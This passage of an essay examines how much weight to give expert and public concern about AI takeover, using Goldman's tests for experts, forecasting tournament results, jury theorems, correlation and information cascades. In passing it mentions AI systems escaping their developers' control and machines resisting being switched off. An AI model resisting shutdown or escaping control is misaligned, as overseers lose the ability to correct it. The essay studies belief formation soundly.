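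The study also had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the argument and how much from sitting in a room with people who found it convincing. The audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than most AI researchers. Soares co-wrote the study, was the speaker whose persuasiveness it measured, and leads an institute that campaigns on the issue.

None of these experiments tested whether the change lasted. It should have persisted for months if people had learned something, but faded if the danger was merely fresh in their minds.

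### Different answers for researchers and the public

Evidence better explains the rise in concern among AI researchers. They changed their forecasts of how fast AI would progress, the subject they had new evidence on, and became slightly more worried during a year when the public worried less. But the 13-year jump in their forecasts after ChatGPT may have been partly a reaction to the excitement, and most of what they learned was about AI's abilities, not its willingness to resist people.

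The alarm of autumn 2026 is harder to attribute to either evidence or salience. In 2023, about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, more than half wanted to slow or pause development of the most powerful models, but that poll was small and asked a different question. By then, researchers had also seen both incidents and heavy news coverage of them.

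For the public, salience probably explains much of the decline in 2024 and much of the attention Coxon received. It does not explain why so many people stayed worried between the two waves. Some may have been persuaded by an argument and remembered it. Others may simply distrust AI and say they fear extinction whenever a pollster asks.

To tell whether evidence or salience raised concern, researchers would need to ask the same people every few months how probable they think takeover is, as well as how worried they are. They would also have to count news stories about the danger, and record separately when AI became more capable and when it escaped its developers' control. An experiment could give some people the full argument and others only frightening headlines, then question everyone again six months later.

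If coverage dies down in the months after September 2026 while AI keeps improving and the control problems remain unsolved, people who were following the evidence should stay worried. If concern instead falls as it did in 2024, that would be strong evidence that news coverage had been sustaining it.

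## Whose endorsement should count?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for the same body of research. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun considers the chance effectively zero. Someone who knows little about machine learning can't settle the disagreement by checking their reasoning, so has to decide how much to trust each of them.

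In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between rival experts without becoming an expert. In one of his examples, a driver sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver can reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about whether an expert is in a position to know: the arguments each side gives, the number of other experts who agree, third parties' ratings (including degrees and prizes), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

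### Applying the five tests to AI

Goldman separates claims that only experts can check from claims that a novice can check too. Whether training tends to give a model goals its developers didn't intend is a question for experts. But a historian or a well-read voter might judge as well as an engineer whether competing companies would stop because of a danger they weren't sure about. So a novice can directly check some of the case for worrying about AI takeover.

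A novice can also watch the experts argue. If one rebuts every point and the other never replies, Goldman takes that as a modest sign that the first knows more. But he warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice. Nate Soares had been making his case for years before he answered questions about it at Harvard, so we would expect him to answer fluently whether or not he was right. Neither side has won that clearly in print. Critics such as David Thorstad have rebutted versions of the argument that capable machines would seek power, and Swoboda and colleagues have answered several of the standard objections to it.

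Counting the experts on each side helps only if they formed their views at least partly independently, and a list of names doesn't show whether they did.

Credentials don't help much either. Goldman treats a degree or a prize as other experts' agreement that someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. Experts haven't agreed on methods for predicting an AI takeover, so they can't certify that anyone has mastered them. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so the award gives no reason to trust one of them over the others about takeover.

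Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. Predictions of AI takeover can't usefully be checked this way. If one came true, it would be too late to use the record, and if nothing had happened by 2040, that would hardly refute someone who gave takeover a 10% chance by 2100. A novice has to rely on the experts' records of predicting related things, mainly how fast AI improves.

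### What each group knows

The danger of AI takeover depends on how AI systems work, how fast they improve, and how companies, governments and the public respond to them, and nobody is an expert on all three.

Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates endorsed the concern as outsiders. As a physicist, Hawking could say with authority that no known law of nature prevents a machine from being cleverer than a brain. That is a good answer to people who think such a machine is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone will build one or lose control of it. Musk and Gates had run technology companies, so they knew something about how firms behave when rivals are close behind. Otherwise, their endorsements mainly showed that intelligent people with access to good advice found the argument plausible, and someone who has read the argument carefully learns little from that.

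Few people know as much about how neural networks learn as Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who can also see current progress firsthand. Their long-range forecasts have been less impressive, since Hinton and Bengio both say they once expected human-level AI to arrive decades later than they expect now. None of the three has special training in how societies respond to new technology.

Knowing how today's systems work may also be a poor guide to very different future systems. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that experts disagree about whether AI will transform society largely because they view history and technological change differently. They want the debate to draw on a wider range of expertise. They set aside whether the transformation would be harmful, so their argument bears only indirectly on takeover. They also report that Hinton has attributed the difference between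 optimists and pessimists to temperament, and has called himself "mildly depressed".

If Hinton is right about that, his technical eminence adds little weight to his side of the disagreement with LeCun. But he may be too modest, since a lifelong gloomy temperament wouldn't explain why he became alarmed only in 2023.

People who study AI risk full time try to cover the whole question, including parts that fall between disciplines, such as how a race between companies affects safety testing. Goldman distinguishes experts in a strong sense, who have many true beliefs about a field's main questions, from experts in a weak sense, who know the evidence and arguments thoroughly but may still be wrong about those questions. Full-time risk researchers are clearly experts in the weak sense. Whether they are experts in the strong sense depends on how dangerous AI is, which is the point in dispute.

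They may also share a bias. Goldman notes that a research community competing for money might habitually exaggerate its evidence to outsiders, and that novices find this hard to detect. His point also applies to machine learning researchers, who may prefer to think their work is safe.

### Does studying the danger make people worry?

If people who learn about AI safety become more worried, that would be a reason to give the specialists extra weight. Severin Field looked for a link between knowledge and worry in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated how well they knew various technical ideas, including "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Steve Omohundro's point that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself. Of the respondents,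 63% had never heard of this idea or had only heard of it. (The abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

The better people knew the idea, the less they agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. Another comparison sounds more dramatic. Of the people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (it means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

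Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who know the research may have learned it because they were already worried. Similarly, someone who can explain "Mercury retrograde" is probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, and that isn't evidence for astrology.

The sample somewhat supports this less flattering reading. Most of the safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey, and people who apply to it probably already care about the subject. Safety researchers were only 9% of respondents, but they rejected the claim that the risks are overstated much more firmly than anyone else, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. That small group could account for much of the correlation.

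Field also ran an experiment that bears on the direction of causation. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts: a summary of the problem by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. When he asked for their views again, they had moved slightly towards concern, but the change could easily have been due to chance.

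This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics need only hear the argument to be persuaded. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people, divided among four texts, continued past it, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

Bengio's history is better evidence that knowledge can produce concern. He had known the argument for years before he became alarmed, so concern can't be what led him to it. But he was eventually moved by learning how fast AI was improving, while Field's questions tested familiarity with the ideas of AI safety.

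### The forecasting tournament

A better test would be to have sceptical people study the argument for months. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came close to this in 2022. It brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people who had predicted events accurately up to about two years ahead. From June to October they made forecasts, exchanged arguments and competed for money, some of it for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* is the source of the all-cause figures below. In the last row, the experts are specialists in AI.

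| Median estimate for 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

"Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people remained, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, so a permanent AI takeover that left billions alive would not have counted.

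Hardly any participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule recommends. They think it makes more sense if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

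Four months of exposure to the argument did not make the superforecasters much more concerned. But several participants later complained that the discussion was slow and that anonymous written comments were a poor way to explore a disagreement. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The experts were not a neutral sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a common priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Knowledge of AI wouldn't explain this pattern, so part of the disagreement probably reflects different views of how dangerous the world is in general.

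By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
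|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio for each result, and all four ratios favour the experts, by between 2.2 and 3.7. The results mostly reflect a single surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so the combined ratio should be much closer to that of one result. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65, would be right only if the results were independent.

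The AI experts may also have been lucky that their field moved fast. Climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own subject, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

However, machine learning researchers did better than superforecasters in a separate experiment, which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters at first underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' probabilities matched the results better, while the superforecasters' were still too low. The specialists therefore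 seem to be better judges of how fast AI progresses.

That doesn't make them better judges of extinction risk. Across the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and views about long-term risk. A person can be good at predicting AI test scores without knowing whether a high-scoring machine would resist being switched off. Correcting the superforecasters' error about the speed of AI progress wouldn't bring the two groups' estimates together either. When told to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction from AI to only about 1%.

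### Who gains from a warning?

The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed people who warn about AI as either naive or "self-interested opportunists". Fisher and Severini quote his charge that some chief executives would make more money if regulation protected them from new competitors. Others suspect that the warnings are advertising.

Interests can affect conclusions even when nobody lies. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. It is harder to tell whether an AI company benefits from a warning than what a drug company wants a study to find. The AI company might gain if the warning impressed investors or led to rules that burdened smaller rivals, and lose if it frightened customers or led to strict rules for everyone.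 Andreessen's interests are clearer, since he invests in AI and regulation could cost him money.

OpenAI and Google opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, a year after Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had signed the extinction statement. This counts against the simplest version of the charge that company heads warn about extinction to get regulation, although the companies may have wanted a different law. It also suggests that signing the statement committed Altman and Hassabis to little.

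A warning is usually better evidence when giving it harms the speaker, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company insider has a 60% chance of becoming convinced that AI is dangerous if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The insider's sincere belief that AI is dangerous then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Now suppose that warnings do the speaker no harm and bring publicity, so that every convinced insider gives one and so do half of the unconvinced. An insider would then warn 80% of the time if the danger is real and 60% if it isn't, which gives the warning a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

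Now suppose that insiders who speak out lose their jobs. None of the unconvinced speak out, and only a quarter of the convinced do. The chance of a warning is 15% if the danger is real and 5% if it isn't, so the ratio is back to 3. Warnings are rarer, but each one is stronger evidence. Even a harsher penalty couldn't raise the ratio above 3 in this example, because penalties screen out people who don't believe the warning but not people who believe it by mistake.

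Hinton and Jacob Coxon resigned before giving their warnings, and Evan Hubinger criticised a company he still worked for. These actions are better evidence of sincerity than a signature from a chief executive whose company carries on as before.

But it is hard to say how much any of them gave up. Hinton was 75 and could afford to leave, and he gained a much larger audience by leaving. Someone who resigns from an AI company may lose a high salary but gain admiration, and perhaps a job, from people who fear AI. Outsiders also rarely hear from employees who left unworried, because their views are less newsworthy.

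People paid to study AI risk may also lose funding and friends if they decide that the risk is small, so criticism from inside the field, such as Ben Garfinkel's, deserves extra weight for the same reason as Hinton's warning. LeCun's dismissals are less informative, though not necessarily wrong, because they suited the interests of Meta, his employer in 2023.

Bengio probably comes closest to speaking against his own interest. He was a university professor with no AI company to promote, and his warning cast doubt on the value of his life's work. He has since chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, so he now has some stake in the subject's importance. His change of mind in 2023 is therefore better evidence than anything he has said about the danger since.

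## How much does a long list of endorsers add?

By August 2026 the pause letter of 2023 had 31,810 signatures. According to an eighteenth-century theorem, agreement among that many people would be strong evidence if each were even slightly more likely to be right than wrong and had reached their view independently. But many of the people who warn about AI takeover have read the same books, worked for the same companies or taken money from the same funders. Even weak connections of this kind can make a long list little stronger as evidence than a short one.

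### Condorcet's theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It applies to a group that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote, such as a jury deciding whether a defendant is guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives two conditions. The members must be competent, meaning that each has the same probability, p, of being right, and p is more than one half. They must also be independent, so that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

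If both conditions hold, larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, and the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. For a group with an odd number of members, n:

chance that the majority is right = the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of members who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n.

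Suppose three independent judges are each right 60% of the time. All three are right in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of cases. A particular pair is right while the third judge is wrong in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 14.4% of cases, and there are three pairs, which gives 43.2%. So the majority is right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than any one judge. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98%.

Adding more judges makes the majority less reliable if each judge is right less than half the time. When each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. It isn't obvious whether AI experts are right more than half the time about takeover. People who are usually right about neural networks could still be mostly wrong about machines unlike any that exist, and nobody can check their record on takeovers.

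Independence is even harder to satisfy. A secret ballot stops jurors from influencing each other's votes, but they have all heard the same witnesses. If a lying witness seems honest, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, and a jury of 12,000 would be even more likely than a jury of 12 to convict an innocent defendant.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence condition "notoriously violated" and prove a theorem that allows for misleading evidence. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but no group can be more reliable than the evidence its members share. If that evidence is misleading 30% of the time, a group of experts of any size can be right at most 70% of the time.

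The experts who worry about AI takeover share most of their evidence. They rely on the same arguments about the goals of capable machines, on experiments with much weaker systems, and on incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. If these are a poor guide to more capable systems, they will mislead a thousand experts as easily as one. (Sceptics share most of their evidence too.)

### What a little correlation does

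Statisticians use a correlation, r, to describe how closely judgments move together. It is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges who are always right or wrong together. If every pair in a group of n judges has the same correlation, the group carries about as much information as this number of independent judges, known as the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

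Averaging many judgments cancels out the errors that people make separately, but not the errors they share. If the errors of 350 signatories have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the formula for effective sample size, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), gives 350 ÷ 35.9, so their average is about as informative as the average of 10 independent judgments.

| Correlation | 10 signatories | 350 signatories | 31,810 signatories |
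|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 350 | 31,810 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 78 | 99.7 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A correlation of 0.1 is weak. If two judges are each right 60% of the time, learning that one was right raises the chance that the other was too from 60% to only 64%. Yet at that correlation the effective sample size cannot exceed 10, and going from 350 signatures to 31,810 adds the equivalent of about a quarter of one independent person.

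Ignoring the correlation leads to absurd conclusions. If someone is right 60% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Treating 350 endorsers as independent would mean multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each of them. The combined factor would have 62 digits, which would make even a very unlikely claim almost certain.

The formula is still only a rough guide. Nobody has measured the correlation among people who endorse the concern about AI, and it can't be the same for every pair. Two colleagues at Anthropic probably share more influences than a Chinese AI professor and a specialist in pandemics. The formula also describes the precision of an average, not the chance that a majority is right.

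Two hypothetical groups of 350 people show how much that difference can matter. Each group has one opinion leader, and everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time. In the first group, all the members copy the leader on the same one question in ten and otherwise answer independently. In the second, each member separately has a 32% chance of copying the leader on any question. The correlation between any two members' answers is 0.1 in both groups. But the majority is right about 96% of the time in the first group and only about 60% in the second, where the copied answers nearly always give the leader's side the majority. The second group is therefore no more reliable than its leader, and less reliable than about ten independent people, whose majority would be right about 75% of the time.

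So an outsider needs to know how people came to agree, as well as how often they do. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, use the example of two doctors who give the same diagnosis. The doctors may have read the same test results, had similar training or talked to each other. Each of these could produce the same correlation, but the implications differ. If both doctors relied on one blood test, for instance, repeating the test would be more informative than asking a third doctor to read the result.

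Dependence between sources can even strengthen the evidence. Two positive results from the same device are weaker evidence than results from two different devices if both devices are known to be good. But if nobody knows whether the device works, a repeated result suggests that it isn't just producing noise. Pilditch and colleagues also argue that the standard methods for calculating the effect of dependence fail when the sources belong to a social network in which many of them talk to each other. Any exact figure for how much evidence the list of AI endorsers provides is therefore a guess.

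### Following the people ahead

Correlation can also arise because people watch what others do. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* how people who make good use of each other's decisions can stop adding information of their own. Unlike an availability cascade, this process requires neither vivid stories nor fear of looking foolish.

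Suppose people decide one at a time whether to endorse a claim that is as likely to be true as false. Each has a private impression of the claim, which is right 60% of the time. They can see what earlier people decided, but not why.

The first person has only her own impression to go on, so she follows it. Suppose it is favourable and she endorses the claim. The second person can work out her impression from that. If his own is also favourable, he endorses the claim too. If his is unfavourable, the two impressions cancel and he tosses a coin.

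Now suppose the first two people have endorsed the claim, and the third person's impression is unfavourable. She knows that the first person's impression was favourable and that the second person's probably was. Her own impression cancels out the first person's, but the second person's endorsement is still some evidence for the claim, so she thinks it is about 53% likely to be true and endorses it despite her own impression.

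The fourth person realises that the third would have endorsed the claim whatever she thought. He learns nothing from her decision, so he is in the same position she was in and endorses the claim too, as does everyone after him. If the first two people had both rejected the claim, everyone after them would have rejected it too. If they had disagreed, the third person would have been in the same position as the first.

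A cascade has begun after two people in 76% of cases, and after ten people in more than 99.9%. The chance that the eventual cascade is right is:

p × (p + 1) ÷ (2 × (1 − p + p²))

With p = 0.6 this comes to 0.96 ÷ 1.52, or about 63%. An observer who understood the process should be only 63% confident in the claim after a thousand people in a row had endorsed it, compared with 60% after the first endorsement. If 101 of them had instead voted without seeing each other's choices, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

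An expert who goes first can make things worse. If the first person's impressions are right 61% of the time and everyone else's are right 60% of the time, the second person copies her, and so does everyone after him. If hers are right only 59% of the time, the second person relies on his own, which gives later people more to learn from. Experts do more good near the end of the line, where they are confident enough to contradict everyone before them.

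Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the concern late. Before 2023 most AI researchers rejected the idea of AI takeover, and according to the Montreal memoir, few of them had thought much about it. One would expect this in a cascade of rejection, where people dismiss an idea because their colleagues do. The old consensus against the concern may therefore have contained little more independent judgment than the recent lists in favour of it.

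Such a consensus is fragile because it rests on the impressions of the first few people, however many have joined since. A single piece of public evidence can break it, even if that evidence is weaker than one person's private impression. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe 84 farmers in a New Mexico village who began planting a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old kind. The share growing it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

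Public evidence also makes the final answer more reliable. When private impressions are right 75% of the time, a line of 1,000 people ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time. If about ten pieces of public evidence appear along the way, each no better than one person's impression, this rises to 98%. So ten published experiments could improve reliability more than hundreds of further signatures would.

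The model fits a bare list of names better than the whole debate. People in the model see only each other's decisions. If they could also see the impressions behind those decisions, a long enough run of contrary impressions would correct a mistake. People who warn about AI often publish their reasons, which others can check. But anyone who signed the pause letter after its release could see thousands of earlier names, and adding a name didn't add any reasons.

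### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark, and the other with two dark balls and one light. They chose an urn at random, and six participants took turns looking privately at a ball drawn from it, which was put back each time. Each participant announced a guess about which urn it was and earned money for a correct answer. A single ball pointed to the right urn two thirds of the time.

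In this version of the experiment, a cascade could have formed in 56 rounds and did in 41. Some participants therefore guessed against the ball they had just seen, and some whole groups settled on the wrong urn. Following the earlier guesses was still reasonable, because it gave participants the best chance of being right.

Later evidence suggests that people follow others less than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments of this kind and looked at situations where participants would have earned the most by following others against their own information. On average they earned only 53% of the possible payoff, hardly more than by guessing. (He had to estimate how good each choice was, which may have made some reasonable choices look like mistakes.)

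This stubbornness costs the participants money but helps observers, because people who stick to their own impressions keep revealing them. A real list of endorsers probably contains more independent judgment than the model predicts. However, participants in these experiments know that everyone ahead of them has seen a ball. Someone reading an open letter can't tell how many signatories have studied the question, and may overestimate the number.

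### Shared books, funders and friends

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how people who work on AI safety form and spread their beliefs. It traces how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and describes how these ideas developed and spread through online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

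These channels create different kinds of dependence. A careers adviser who persuades students to work on AI risk affects who will later count as an expert on it. A web forum exposes its readers to the same arguments, often in the same words. A published forecast gives other forecasters a number to start from, and prize judges decide which kinds of work pay.

Recruitment also makes the field more uniform. *Now what?*, a post by someone interested in building the field, describes a common argument among recruiters that anyone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their own impact. The post warns that if everyone did this, nobody would be left to do the research. But recruiting similar people also means the second and third endorsers will tend to share the first one's blind spots.

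Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, escaping some of academia's bad habits but perhaps losing some of its strengths. They may have lost criticism from colleagues with no stake in the subject, which would have made agreement more informative.

Friendship and money connect people who appear on different lists. METR acknowledged in May 2026 that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", according to Mother Jones. If an Anthropic employee and a METR researcher both call the danger urgent, an outsider might count them as an industry insider and an independent evaluator, without knowing that they are friends. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have each invested in Anthropic and also funded groups that warn about AI.

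Ahmed criticises the community more sharply in *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, a Computer Says Maybe podcast episode. She argues that the community depends on a sense of urgency that it keeps recreating. If she is right, the number of alarmed people could grow a lot with very little new evidence.

But almost every field would fail a strict independence test. Climate scientists also share training, methods and funders, and some of their models share components. Shared training may be part of what makes experts competent, so a panel of people with nothing in common could be more independent but right less often. Connections between endorsers are a reason to count them as fewer separate opinions, but not to think they are wrong.

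Experts can also try to set aside what their colleagues think. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer spoke to AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them to answer from their own understanding of the world without deferring to others. This should reduce double counting, but it can't remove the influence of ideas that the experts absorbed from books and arguments years earlier and now regard as their own.

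### Letters without refusals

An open letter would be weak evidence even if every signatory were independent, because it lists only people who agree. Suppose a field has 10,000 experts, and each independently has a 60% chance of becoming worried if a danger is real and a 40% chance if it isn't. About 6,000 will be worried in the first case and about 4,000 in the second. An organiser who wants 350 names can find them either way, so the list has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

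A survey of 350 experts picked at random would be far more useful. It would find about 210 worried experts if the danger were real and about 140 if it weren't, which are easy to tell apart. The main advantage of AI Impacts' surveys over the 2023 statements is that they record how many researchers see little danger. However, some researchers never replied, and those who did are no more independent than the signatories.

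Publishing the names of people who refused to sign would help, but refusals can be hard to interpret. Hinton didn't sign the pause letter because he still worked at Google, and Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't because he thought it was too mild.

### Can a follower add anything?

Most philosophers who write about disagreement accept that dependent opinions add little. Thomas Kelly wrote in 2010 that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Adam Elga, who disagreed with Kelly about much else, thought it completely uncontroversial that an extra opinion should count only to the extent that it is independent of those already considered. Alvin Goldman used a similar principle to argue that novices shouldn't simply count experts. David Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his examples for it are unconvincing.

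Jennifer Lackey developed a fuller objection in 2013. She distinguished people who repeat a claim blindly from people who rely on someone else but still use their own judgment. The second group might check the claim for mistakes, or at least check that the source is usually reliable. She argued that either check makes their agreement additional evidence for outsiders.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett examines her objection using the example of a logic exam. A cheating student sees that Beth and Chad gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and knows that Chad copied from Beth. If Beth is right five times out of six, her answer alone justifies 83% confidence. How much Chad's answer adds depends on how he copies.

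| What Chad does | Chance he agrees if Beth is right | Chance he agrees if Beth is wrong | Credence once he agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies blindly | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Copies, but catches half of her mistakes | 100% | 50% | 91% |
| Works alone and is as good as Beth | 83% | 17% | 96% |

Lackey is right that a follower who checks adds something, and in this example Chad provides more than half the increase that a fully independent student would. But Barnett thinks the example also supports a version of the usual view, that a second opinion adds nothing if anyone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. Chad's checking matters because he might have disagreed. If he always checked but never changed an answer, his agreement would add nothing.

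If Chad instead examines Beth's record and decides to trust her, he gives outsiders a reason to trust her too. Barnett points out that they would have the same reason even if Chad fell ill and never sat the exam. Similarly, a politician who looks into Hinton's career and then repeats his warning provides some evidence that Hinton is reliable, but no separate evidence about AI.

People can be dependent in Barnett's sense without having met. He imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by its strut. Their method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies it. If they all say that a chicken is male, an observer should be 90% confident, just as if only one of them had said so. Even if each of them discovered the method alone, anyone could have predicted that they would agree.

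Two researchers in different countries may both find Nick Bostrom's argument convincing. If nearly everyone with their training and way of thinking would accept it, the second researcher's endorsement adds little evidence that it is correct. The endorsement adds more if the researcher worked through the argument looking for errors and could have rejected it, as Ben Garfinkel and David Thorstad rejected parts of it.

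Philosophers have mostly argued about this without numbers. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* says that neither side had estimated how much dependence reduces a group's competence, and tries to estimate it using jury theorems. For AI, a reasonable approach is to ask how likely each endorser was to disagree. A new employee of an AI safety charity who calls takeover a serious danger was almost certain to say so, since people who doubt it rarely apply for the job.

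### People who resisted first

On this approach, late converts who had resisted the idea deserve the most weight. Someone who had followed Bengio's mailing-list argument with his student would probably have expected him to keep playing down the danger. His public alarm in 2023 was therefore much more informative than another warning from Yudkowsky, who had been giving them for twenty years.

Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be. Both men were reacting to the same language models, in the same few months, after long careers in the same branch of AI. If those models gave a false impression of how fast AI would improve, they misled both men.

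The same problem affects more recent converts. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that some industry watchers once more sceptical of such arguments had partly changed their minds. It called METR's report on Anthropic the most influential new evidence. If ten sceptics changed their minds because of that report, they would mostly be repeating its findings, and Anthropic had redacted the evidence they would have needed to check it.

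People who remain unconvinced after studying the argument also deserve weight. Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008 without being persuaded, and Yann LeCun has seen much the same research as Hinton and Bengio. Their continued scepticism is now easy to predict, so each new statement of it adds little, but their original rejection of the argument still counts. No open letter collects the names of such sceptics, and the closest thing to a list may be the superforecasters of 2022, who heard the case for months, had money at stake, and hardly changed their forecasts.

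## How often have fringe ideas that became respectable proved true?

Nobody knows. Historians have studied many ideas that experts first rejected and later accepted, but no one seems to have listed the fringe ideas of some period, followed them all, and counted how many became respectable and how many of those were right. People pick examples instead, and they can find them both for worrying about AI takeover (continental drift) and against it (the population bomb).

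The share of fringe ideas that become respectable is different from the share of newly respectable ideas that are true. Suppose a century produces 1,000 fringe ideas, of which 20 are true, and that 10 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones become respectable. Only 2% of the fringe ideas become respectable, but half of those that do are true. If 90 false ideas had become respectable instead of 10, the share becoming respectable would rise to 10%, but only a tenth of those would be true. Most fringe ideas are false in both cases, so that fact alone is little evidence about whether an idea that has already become respectable is true. Famous examples of true ideas that experts once laughed at are no more helpful, because experts also laughed at the false ideas they later accepted.

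### The nearest things to a count

Philosophers of science have argued about the related question of how often accepted theories survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes the "pessimistic induction", the argument that because scientists have abandoned many successful theories, they will probably abandon today's too. Its supporters usually list abandoned theories, such as the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. But *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* points out that projecting a past failure rate onto the present requires a random sample, and nobody chose these examples at random.

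For *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi searched two modern science dictionaries and a companion to the history of science for words such as "theory" and "entity", and picked 40 of the 1,046 results at random. He judged that scientists still accept 32 of these ideas, including electrons and enzymes, have abandoned three, and are still debating five.

This is better evidence than a list of favourite examples, but it probably makes science look too successful. A modern chemistry dictionary mostly includes what chemists now believe, so an idea that chemists accepted in 1850 and dropped by 1900 is less likely to appear. Few of the 40 ideas were ever on the fringe, though "jumping genes", pieces of DNA that move around the genome, arguably were. Barbara McClintock described them around 1950, and many geneticists took decades to see their importance. Mizrahi lists them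 as debated, although biologists have long accepted them.

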